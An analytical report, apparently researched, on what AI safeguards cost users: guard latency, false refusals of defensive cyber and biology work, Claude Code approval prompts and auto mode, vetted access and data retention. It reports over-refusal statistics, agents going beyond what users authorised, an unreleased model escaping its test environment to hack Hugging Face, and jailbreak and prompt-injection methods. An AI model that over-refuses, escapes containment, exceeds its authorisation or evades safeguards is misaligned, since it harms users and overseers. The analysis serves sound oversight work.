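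Guard models take far longer when they write out their reasons than when they give only a label. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared guard models using an accuracy score out of 100 that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. Llama Guard 3, which gives only a label, took 29 milliseconds and scored 69 at spotting harmful requests. GuardReasoner, which writes an explanation first, took 792 milliseconds and scored 81. But Qwen3Guard, which writes no explanation, took 64 milliseconds and scored 84 on its more lenient setting. The paper's own model, which reasons in internal numbers instead of words, took 57 milliseconds and scored 83. Written reasons may still help a person reviewing a decision, but in this comparison they were a slow way to improve accuracy.

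Some checks also take much longer than the typical time. The version of *Reflex-Guard* (2026) that uses logistic regression, a simple statistical method, has a median delay of 41 milliseconds, but one request in a hundred is delayed by 326 milliseconds or more. This hardly matters to someone who asks a single question, but an AI agent that makes 100 requests during a task has a 63% chance of at least one delay that long, if the delays are independent.

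The delay also depends on when the system runs its checks. *SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for an answer of 160 tokens in 16 sentence-sized pieces, with 36 milliseconds per check. If the system waits for the complete answer and checks it once, it adds only 36 milliseconds to the total time, but the user sees nothing until the end. If it stops after every piece, it adds 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. It can also check each piece while the model writes the next. The added time is then

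15 × Δ + 36 milliseconds,

where Δ is how much longer a check takes than writing a piece, or zero if the check is faster. A model that writes 100 tokens a second needs 100 milliseconds for a piece, so Δ is zero and the total delay is 36 milliseconds. At 500 tokens a second a piece takes only 20 milliseconds, and the delay rises to 276. A faster model therefore needs a faster guard.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) applies the same reasoning to single tokens. In its tests, the smaller of two Llama models produced a token every 9.8 milliseconds and the larger every 99.2 milliseconds. A 36-millisecond check after every token would keep up with the larger model but not the smaller one.

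These calculations assume that the check does not slow the model down, which may not be true. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports that its safeguard increased the time to the first token from 104 to 127 milliseconds for a 1,000-token prompt. A 1,024-token answer took 21.7 seconds instead of 19.3, about 12% longer. Users might notice the extra two seconds, though most would not notice the later start.

A company can avoid the wait by sending the answer before the check finishes. OpenAI does this with Safety Reasoner in some cases and intervenes afterwards if it finds a problem. This makes the check partly reactive, since the user may already have seen the harmful content.

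### Diminishing returns among agents

Checks add up faster when AI agents work over many steps. Das and Fioretto (2026) point out in *NEUROFILTER* that many defences for agents call an additional model, often a larger one, on every turn. If several agents work together, the messages between them also need checking.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured the benefit of extra checking in a team of agents. They planted a false claim in the agents' messages and tested whether it reached the finished work. Their defence splits each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, lets through those that agree and sends back those that conflict. It has three settings for uncertain claims. Speed passes them on with a warning label, Balanced verifies those from the most influential agents, and Strict verifies them all. The table also includes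 a simpler defence in which each agent reviews its own work. A safe completion is a task that ends with a usable result free of the planted error.

| Defence | Tasks completed safely | Tokens per safe completion | Seconds per safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

Moving from self-review to Speed uses about two-thirds more tokens and nearly triples the share of tasks completed safely. Moving from Speed to Strict uses 2.7 times as many tokens and raises that share by 5 percentage points. Counting the extra tokens used across all tasks, each additional safe completion takes about 300,000 tokens when a company moves from Speed to Balanced, and about 1.3 million when it moves from Balanced to Strict. These figures are rough because the completion rates are rounded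 and a difference of two points is small. Whether the move to Strict is worthwhile depends on the harm an error would do. Using 1.3 million tokens might be justified to prevent a wrong instruction to a payment system, but probably not to prevent a wrong figure in a draft report.

Results also differed widely between the three agent frameworks tested, which the averages don't show. On LangGraph, Balanced raised safe completions from 58% to 86% against one kind of planted message, using 2.7 times as many tokens. Against another kind, it used just as many extra tokens without increasing safe completions. On AutoGen, Speed already achieved at least 97% safe completions in every test, so Strict could improve little despite using more than twice as many tokens.

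Xie and colleagues also tested two existing defences that used fewer tokens per safe completion than Speed. These defences kept the planted error out of more than three-quarters of the results, but mostly by stopping the work. Only 11% of tasks under one defence and 16% under the other ended safely with a usable result. For a company that needs the work finished, the lost tasks would matter much more than the tokens saved on checking. Xie and colleagues had adapted both defences to compare with their own, so the defences might do better in the settings they were designed for.

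## Legitimate requests that safeguards refuse

Classifiers that use less compute still make mistakes. Anthropic's probe-based system refuses about 0.05% of live traffic, or one request in 2,000, including some legitimate requests. Serious misuse is probably much rarer than that on a general-purpose service, so even an accurate classifier can be wrong nearly every time it blocks a request.

### Why most blocks are mistakes

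Suppose a service receives 10 million harmless requests a day and 100 real attempts at serious misuse. Its classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless requests, which is 5,000 a day, and correctly blocks 95 of the 100 real attempts. Only 95 of the day's 5,095 blocks, or 1.9%, are correct.

In general, if a share π of all requests is harmful, and the classifier blocks a share *t* of the harmful requests and a share *f* of the harmless ones, then

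share of blocks that are correct = π*t* ÷ (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*).

Even if the classifier caught all 100 attacks, only 2.0% of its blocks would be correct, because it would still block 5,000 harmless requests. That share depends much more on how common misuse is and how often the classifier blocks harmless requests than on how many attacks it catches.

| Real attempts a day | False-refusal rate | Attempts caught | Harmless requests blocked | Blocks that are correct |
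|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 950 | 5,000 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 9,500 | 5,000 | 66% |
| 100 | 0.005% | 95 | 500 | 16% |

A single block is therefore weak evidence against a user. If the company in the first row banned people after one block, it would ban people for more than 50 innocent requests for each real attempt. Repeated blocks are better evidence, because someone who makes 20 harmful attempts can expect about 19 blocks, while someone who makes 20 harmless requests has a 1% chance of getting any. But this assumes that errors are spread randomly across users, and a toxicologist who asks about poisons all day may get as many blocks as an attacker.

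### From one request to a whole session

People notice refusals over a whole session of work. If each request has a chance *f* of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one wrong block in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When *f* is 0.05%, a session of 50 requests has about a 2.5% chance of a wrong block, or one session in 40. An AI agent that makes 1,000 requests during a long task has a 39% chance.

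This calculation also treats errors as independent. In 1,000 sessions of 50 requests, a 0.05% rate gives 25 wrong blocks. Independent errors would interrupt about 25 sessions, but errors that came in groups of five would interrupt only five sessions, and each of those users would lose five answers.

One block can also affect later requests. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that after a fallback, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The safeguard may then trigger again because the original request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can cause a block.

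### Refusals at a student cyber-defence competition

An average refusal rate over all traffic can hide a much higher rate among people whose work resembles misuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend working computer systems against professional hackers. Campbell and colleagues work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests models. They count every refusal as a mistake because the competition authorises the students' defensive work.

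The study covers three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. A program searched the answers for phrases such as "I'm unable to" and found 291 refusals, 12.2% of all answers. Claude refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rate also varied with the task.

| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weak points in a computer's settings) | 43.8% |
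| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models also refused more often when a request contained words that attackers often use. Campbell and colleagues listed eleven such words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of them and 11.2% of the others, a ratio of 2.72. These percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained a listed word, and that roughly 36 of the 291 refusals were of those requests. About seven in eight refusals were therefore of requests that contained none of the words.

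Campbell and colleagues looked for that trigger by training simple statistical models to predict which requests would be refused. A model given only the listed words and any claim of authorisation did little better than guessing, but one given a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning did much better. They conclude that the AI models react to a general resemblance to harmful requests, which defenders can't avoid because they have to discuss attacks.

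The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students explained themselves with a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues removed these statements from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. One explanation they suggest is that attackers often pretend to be authorised, so models learn to treat the claim as a warning sign. The rate reached 50% when a request contained both a claim of authorisation and a listed word, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

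The 12.2% refusal rate is probably too high. Three of the researchers read a sample of 200 answers and judged 35% to be refusals, while the program counted 50%. One phrase it searched for, "could be used for", can easily appear in a helpful answer. If the program over-counted by the same proportion throughout, the true rate would be about 8.5%, but this correction is rough because refusals were evidently far more common in the sample than in the full set. It is also unclear whether the 12.2% includes vague, unhelpful answers. The paper counts them as refusals, but *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes the figure as outright refusals only.

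The differences between tasks are also uncertain. Another program put each request in the first category whose keywords matched, so a question about hardening a server against malware would count as malware analysis. Knowing the category helped very little in predicting refusals. Some refusals are easier to defend than the study suggests. One student, who wanted to train a team, asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The request may be legitimate, but an attacker could use the same tool.

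The study also doesn't show how much the refusals hurt the students. Campbell and colleagues set out to compare teams' refusal rates with their scores, but report no result. All three models are old. Each request was a single message, so we don't know how often the students could have got an answer by rephrasing.

Even 8.5% is 170 times the 0.05% in the invented example. The same service could have both rates. If one request in 1,000 came from people like these students, refusing 8.5% of their requests would add less than 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate, so a company that watches only the overall rate could miss the problem.

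### A cautious launch

Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers triggered rarely on average but very often in particular fields. When Anthropic launched the model on June 9, 2026, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Anthropic's apps sent flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that these deliberately cautious classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

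That figure is hard to compare with a rate per request, because the launch post gives no session length. If blocks were independent and a typical session had 50 requests, blocks in 5% of sessions would mean that the classifiers flagged about 0.1% of requests. With 10 requests per session, they would have flagged about 0.5%. The 5% figure includes correct blocks as well as false ones.

Independent testers ran into far more blocks because their tests contain many science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collected their results. Artificial Analysis, which runs a broad set of tests, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, the fallback rate was about 35%. Vals AI, another testing company, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

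Vals AI also measured how much the fallback helped on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when every block counted as a failure, so Opus must have correctly answered nearly 38% of the whole test. A student who asked one of those questions would have lost little with the fallback. The difference matters more to developers who use the API, where a flagged request ends in a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

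Performance fell more on harder tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% for those that the safeguards redirected to Opus. The redirected tasks may have been harder to begin with, so the safeguards may not explain the whole gap.

In return, Anthropic got a system that was hard to break. In a bug bounty, which pays people to report weaknesses, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that would unlock a wide range of harmful answers. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. But Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, thought the safeguards were too strict. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes him calling them "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

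### The hidden restriction

Researchers complained most about the safeguard they could not see, which limited help with building advanced language models. Anthropic had disclosed it in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, where it reports its safety tests, and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. That would be about 3,000 requests a day in the hypothetical service that receives 10 million.

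Goldman reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had worked on Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, objected that the limit would hinder people who develop AI for medical research. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* mainly criticises the hidden limit. The visible filters may frustrate users, but the newsletter considers Anthropic consistent in using them.

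*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's practical reason for hiding the safeguard. Attackers who can see each block can change a request little by little until it gets through, so a visible safeguard has to withstand such probing, which takes time to achieve. A hidden one can cover a narrower set of requests, so Anthropic could launch sooner and block fewer harmless requests.

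Within two days of launch, Anthropic stopped keeping the safeguard's actions secret and promised to send flagged requests openly to Opus 4.8, so researchers would know when the safeguard had acted. But it would probably act more often, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false refusals while it adjusted the classifiers.

### Why Anthropic suspended the model

The US government's order of June 12 kept Fable 5 offline for about 18 days. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source at Anthropic, that officials called the company at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take the model down. A letter imposing export controls arrived at about 5:30, and users lost access by about 10.

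The government complained that the safeguards blocked too little, since Amazon's researchers had found a way past them. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) adds that officials were reportedly also worried about unauthorised Chinese access. None of these accounts gives false refusals as a reason for the order.

Anthropic and administration officials disagreed about whether the safeguards had failed in any important way. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, summarised the technique as "Fix this code" (Fortune, 2026). Administration officials maintained that the technique unlocked dangerous abilities, according to a later Fortune article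 (2026).

Finding and fixing flaws is routine defensive work, and Anthropic places the behaviour inside its safety margin, among the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block anyway. If Anthropic is right, its caution helped to create the problem, because with a narrower margin the model would have answered and nobody would have called the answer a jailbreak. A wide margin gives a company more room for error, but it also makes more harmless answers look like safeguard failures.

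In this episode, Anthropic also faced a much harsher penalty for failing to block a request than for refusing legitimate ones. Widespread false refusals brought complaints, and it promised improvements, but one reported failure to block took the product off the market. A company that expects this treatment has good reason to block too much, and the classifier Anthropic trained before the model's return did flag more harmless coding requests. Anthropic has since proposed a shared scale for judging jailbreaks, based partly on how much they add to what people can already do with other tools. If governments accepted such a scale, a company could leave a minor bypass unfixed instead of blocking more ordinary work.

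### Narrowing the biology block

Fable 5's biology safeguards were broad because the same knowledge can be used to develop treatments or to cause harm. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that checks a single request about such a toxin may be unable to tell whether the user wants to develop a drug or poison someone. Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Anthropic decided this was no longer enough once its models could plan real laboratory work.

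After the launch, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment and retrained the classifier. These changes produced the 85% cut in biology fallbacks that the company announced on August 7. Most of the requests that now get through are about ordinary health matters, schoolwork and clinical care. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, so the model remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

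The 85% figure counts all fallbacks, so it doesn't measure how many mistakes remain. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on dangerous research, but didn't publish how many harmful requests now get through. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

How much the broad block hurt biologists depends on the alternative. Holding the whole model back until August would have been worse overall. Biologists would have kept using Opus, which the fallback gave them anyway, and everyone else would have lost about two months of Fable 5, not counting the suspension. Launching in June with August's classifier would have given biology users two months of better answers, but Anthropic didn't have that classifier in June.

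Some users also pay for refusals. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and language-model-development classifiers block before the model writes anything. The charge is meant to make probing the safeguards more expensive for attackers. Anthropic chose these categories because they have the lowest false-refusal rates. It does not charge for such blocks in cybersecurity, which suggests that false refusals are more common there. It also tells users who do routine security work to expect frequent fallbacks.

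### Refusals during incident response

When a hosted model refuses to explain a piece of malicious code, a security analyst has to do the work by hand while the attack continues. The attacker can use an open model with few restrictions, or remove the safety training from one. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, calls this burden on defenders a "safety penalty". Talos thinks the penalty used to be worth accepting because the best hosted models were far ahead. In its view, open models have now closed most of the gap in reasoning, so defenders accept the restrictions for little benefit.

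Talos's main evidence is an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Talos writes that Hugging Face's main cloud model refused to help investigate, and that switching to an open model delayed the response.

The first claim agrees with the account of the victim, Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its team first tried leading models from commercial providers, whose safeguards blocked requests containing large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. DeepLearning.AI's article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. If so, Anthropic's usual fallback to Opus would not have solved the problem, because Opus has its own safeguards.

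Hugging Face does not confirm the delay. The failed attempts and the switch to another model must have taken some time, but the company doesn't report how much. Its team switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on Hugging Face's own machines. The team then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually take days. The refusals came after the company had detected the intrusion, so they did not help the attacker get in or stay hidden at the start. Hugging Face also saw an advantage in the switch, because the stolen passwords and other sensitive data in the logs never left its systems.

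Hugging Face already had the hardware and skill to run a large open model at short notice, but Talos points out that most organisations don't. For them, a refusal could mean days of manual work. The incident supports the claim that safeguards can block urgent defensive work, but it doesn't show how much harm this causes, and Talos gives no figures.

Talos wants defenders to control the limits on the models they use. The most direct way is to buy chips and run an open model, which is expensive and needs rare skills. Renting cloud capacity for one costs less up front, but capacity without the provider's own filters is often scarce. A security team could also keep using a hosted model and automatically send any requests it refuses to a less restricted one. This reverses Anthropic's fallback, which sends flagged requests to a model that can do less harm. Talos's most speculative idea is for companies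 in the same industry to share a model, but they would have to agree on its rules and might all need it during the same attack.

Any of these would shift part of the burden of a provider's safeguards onto its customers, who would have to maintain a second system. Hugging Face similarly recommends that defenders choose and test, before an incident, a model they can run themselves. But it adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

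Talos's argument depends on how much better hosted models are at the task in question. GLM-5.2 was good enough to reconstruct an attack from logs, so blocking that work on a hosted model inconvenienced the defender and would hardly have stopped an attacker. Anthropic claims that its strongest models find and exploit software flaws better than any others. If that is true, refusing to help with those tasks withholds something attackers can't easily get elsewhere. Safeguards are therefore much easier to justify for requests to write new attacks than for requests to analyse logs of past ones, even though both kinds of request use many of the same words.

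### What a missed attack is worth

Developers reply that refusing a legitimate request is less serious than allowing a harmful one. Anthropic accepted many false refusals in biology because it thought a single case of misuse could be catastrophic. By this reasoning, a classifier can be worth having even if 98% of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

In the hypothetical service, the classifier makes about 53 false refusals for every correct one. Blocking is worthwhile if the average misuse attempt it stops would have done more than 53 times as much damage as a false refusal. If each false refusal costs a user $1 in lost time, 5,000 a day cost about $1.8 million a year. If misuse could cause a disaster with $10 billion in damage, the classifier would offset that cost by lowering the yearly chance of the disaster by about 0.02 percentage points.

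But a developer usually has to decide how strict to make the classifier, and this comparison is only between having it and having none. Suppose that a wider safety margin would catch 98 attempts instead of 95, but raise the false-refusal rate from 0.05% to 0.5%. The company would block 45,000 more harmless requests a day to stop three more attempts. At $1 a refusal, each extra attempt stopped would cost $15,000. That is well worth paying if the attempt might have led to a biological weapon, but far too much for most small frauds.

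The benefit also shrinks if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If nine in ten of the people the classifier stops get that help from an open model, the block prevents only a tenth of the damage. Anthropic's reply is therefore weaker the more widely other models share an ability, and the abilities at issue in the June suspension were already common.

False refusals also vary in cost. If just one of the 5,000 each day blocks a defender during a live attack and costs their organisation $100,000, the average rises from $1 to $21, and the yearly total from $1.8 million to about $38 million. Most of the cost would then come from a handful of users. If a developer could identify those users before an attack, it could avoid much of that cost without relaxing the safeguards for everyone else.

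## Approval prompts, identity checks and data retention

Safeguards can take up users' time and reduce their privacy even when no request is refused. One example is the approval prompt in coding agents, which are AI models that edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. One bad command can delete work or send passwords to a stranger. Until August 2026, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, by default asked permission before it changed a file or ran most commands, and waited until the user answered. It still does this in manual mode.

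Suppose a programmer gets 100 permission prompts a day from an AI agent and spends 10 seconds on each. Answering them takes about 17 minutes, and the work stops for longer whenever a prompt appears while the programmer is at lunch.

### Prompts that users stop reading

Frequent prompts also protect users less. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to object, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

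An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check, which Anthropic was about to make standard, blocked 89% of the same commands.

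The testers weren't risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a programmer with a live database. Having nothing at risk wouldn't explain why they got worse during a session, but boredom with a paid task might.

Many users turn the prompts off, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with them bypassed. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. An irritating safeguard can give less protection than its designers planned because users remove it.

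### Sandboxes and automatic approval

In October 2025 Anthropic introduced a sandbox for Claude Code. The agent can change files only in the project's folder and contact only approved servers, and within those limits it doesn't need to ask permission. Anthropic found that this cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. In the example above, 16 prompts a day would remain, taking under three minutes in total. The sandbox needs both limits because an agent with free network access could send out the user's login keys, and one with free access to files could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

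Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic's 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users have to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and that tasks that need access to the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation.

Auto mode instead hands most approvals to another AI model. The agent can read files and edit those in its project without a check, since users can review such edits later. Other actions go to a classifier that works as a two-stage cascade. The first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons before it decides. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

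Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its staff, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 52 real cases of "overeager" behaviour, in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. In one case, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

| Classifier | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
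|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

For every 10,000 harmless actions, the second stage prevents 810 from being wrongly blocked. But it raises the share of overeager actions that get through from about 7% to about 17%, so Anthropic accepted more risk in exchange for less friction. The 17% figure is based on only 52 examples, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

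A wrong block is less disruptive in Claude Code than in a chat. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to do the task or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned approval prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for those who check every action carefully. Few people seem to do so. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, an AI model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

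Outside testers also tried prompt injection, which hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file it reads. In auto mode, all 720 attempts against each of three Claude models failed. But even with permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded, so most of the protection in that test came from the models themselves.

Auto mode is a preventive measure that reduces friction. It uses a few extra tokens for each action it checks. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for these tokens and made auto mode the default on most subscription plans. Business users of auto mode submit about 25% more finished pieces of code, though the most productive teams may have been the first to adopt it.

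### Vetted access to less restricted models

Requests about hacking and biology are harder to classify, because a defender and an attacker may type the same thing. Saying "I'm authorised" doesn't help much, and in the student cyber-defence competition the models refused more often when students said they were authorised. A trusted-access programme checks the claim outside the conversation, then gives approved users a model with fewer restrictions.

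Partners in Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, can use Claude Mythos, the same underlying model as Fable with some of the safeguards removed. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), by the business research firm Forrester, reports that Glasswing had about 50 partners in April 2026 and 150 by June. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, went to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

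In November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed every version of Mythos as limited to approved partners. Other customers have to ask their Anthropic account team about access, and this requirement presumably favours companies large enough to have one.

OpenAI has a public application process. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added further levels in April. The programme, now called Daybreak, has two levels above ordinary access.

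| Level | Who can apply | What users get |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Ordinary safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work, on some models |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals on more models, including the strongest, and access to specialised hacking models |

An individual who applies for Blue must be at least 18, pay for a subscription and pass an identity check. OpenAI also requires two secure ways to sign in, one of which must be a physical security key (a small device that proves who is signing in). Setting this up disables passwords and ordinary email recovery, so a user who loses every key may lose the account for good. These sign-in rules make an approved account harder to steal, which matters because a thief would also get the account's looser safeguards. Organisations may have to describe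 their security work and what they plan to use the models for.

OpenAI then reviews the application, and meeting every requirement doesn't guarantee approval. Its overview of Daybreak sets no time limit for a decision. A company that applies during an attack, as Hugging Face might have needed to in July, can't count on getting access before the attack ends.

Some defenders can't get the access they need. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff can't overturn a failed identity check. Individuals can't apply for Red, so the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra normally still apply to them even after they pass every check. A security firm may test a client's systems with the client's permission, but it can't build its Daybreak access into a product for clients.

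Users can also lose approval through no fault of their own. After a technical error in its verification process, OpenAI removed the affected Blue users' access and told them to apply again, with no guarantee that they would get it back.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a day that look like hacking, 9,900 from defenders and 100 from attackers. If it blocks them all, it makes 9,900 false refusals. Now suppose it adopts one of these programmes and lets verified users through. If those users send 80% of the defenders' requests and 2% of the attackers', false refusals fall to 1,980, all of them for unverified defenders, and only two harmful requests succeed.

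But attackers now send 98 of the 2,078 requests from unverified users, or 4.7%, up from 1%. This gives the company more reason to be strict with unverified users, although most of them are still defenders. Someone who can't pass the checks, or doesn't want to hand over identity documents, may face more refusals because other people have passed.

### Why monitoring needs stored conversations

Identity checks don't stop a vetted user who turns out to be dishonest, or a criminal using a stolen login. To catch these people, a company has to watch how they use the model, and some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. The company can link these attempts to one user, or to several accounts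 working together, only if it keeps the requests after checking them.

Anthropic therefore began keeping all prompts and answers from its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. This changed little for most business customers. *How long do you store my organization's data?* explains that Anthropic normally deletes API data within 30 days. For Fable and Mythos, 30 days is the minimum instead of the usual maximum.

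The rule had a much larger effect on customers with a zero data retention agreement, under which Anthropic had promised to keep nothing. Forrester warned that using the new models would void the agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out. Anthropic confirms in its terms that zero retention is not available by default for these models, but existing agreements still apply to all its other models. A customer could therefore keep its old privacy terms and use an older model, or turn on retention in a separate workspace and use Fable there.

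Anthropic's automated systems search the stored data for misuse, and only a small group of approved staff can read a conversation, for example after those systems have flagged it. Anthropic doesn't use business customers' data for training without explicit permission.

These limits don't help customers that aren't allowed to let an outside company hold their data. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes Anthropic's earlier admission that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

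### Moving the data back to the customer

In September 2026 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud storage and hold the encryption keys. Metz reports that an early version was due to start on November 23, with Anthropic's software scanning the data for about 15 minutes at a time. When the software finds something suspicious, the customer receives the details and decides what to do, while Anthropic receives an alert that doesn't include the conversation. Until the system is ready for everyone, Anthropic offers some eligible customers zero retention.

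This avoids much of the loss of privacy but gives customers more work. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the service is free, but cloud providers charge for storing and moving the data. Anthropic expects these fees to be trivial. The larger burden is probably staff time, since customers' own employees have to review the alerts.

OpenAI, by contrast, kept zero data retention for eligible API customers, though it agrees in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks may appear only across several interactions. It is developing Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find such patterns and, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero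 data retention* pointed out that outsiders could not check that claim, because OpenAI had not published the technical details when it announced the system in August.

Stored data could also reduce false refusals. A company that can recognise suspicious patterns later has less need to block every doubtful request immediately, and it can study past blocks to find its classifier's mistakes. Forrester lists fewer false positives among Anthropic's stated reasons for the rule. But any improvement reaches customers in general, and a customer that accepts retention doesn't get a looser classifier in return. OpenAI's Daybreak approval doesn't include zero retention, so a security team that needs both fewer refusals and strict privacy has to arrange them separately.

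These burdens are heaviest for small customers, because much of the work is the same whatever their size. If reviewing the terms, setting up storage and passing the checks took 40 hours, that would be about 14 seconds per user for a bank with 10,000 users, but 10 hours per user for a law firm with four. Anthropic designed its new system with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks, which have security and compliance teams to run it. A small firm that decides the work isn't worthwhile will probably stay on an older model, and counts of false refusals won't include what it loses by doing so.

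## What repair after an incident costs

Stored conversations help a company find misuse only if someone notices the warning signs and acts on them. Repair involves detecting the problem, containing it, fixing the cause, checking that the fix works, and dealing with the people harmed. Harm usually continues until the problem is contained, so an incident can do a lot of damage even when the cause is easy to fix.

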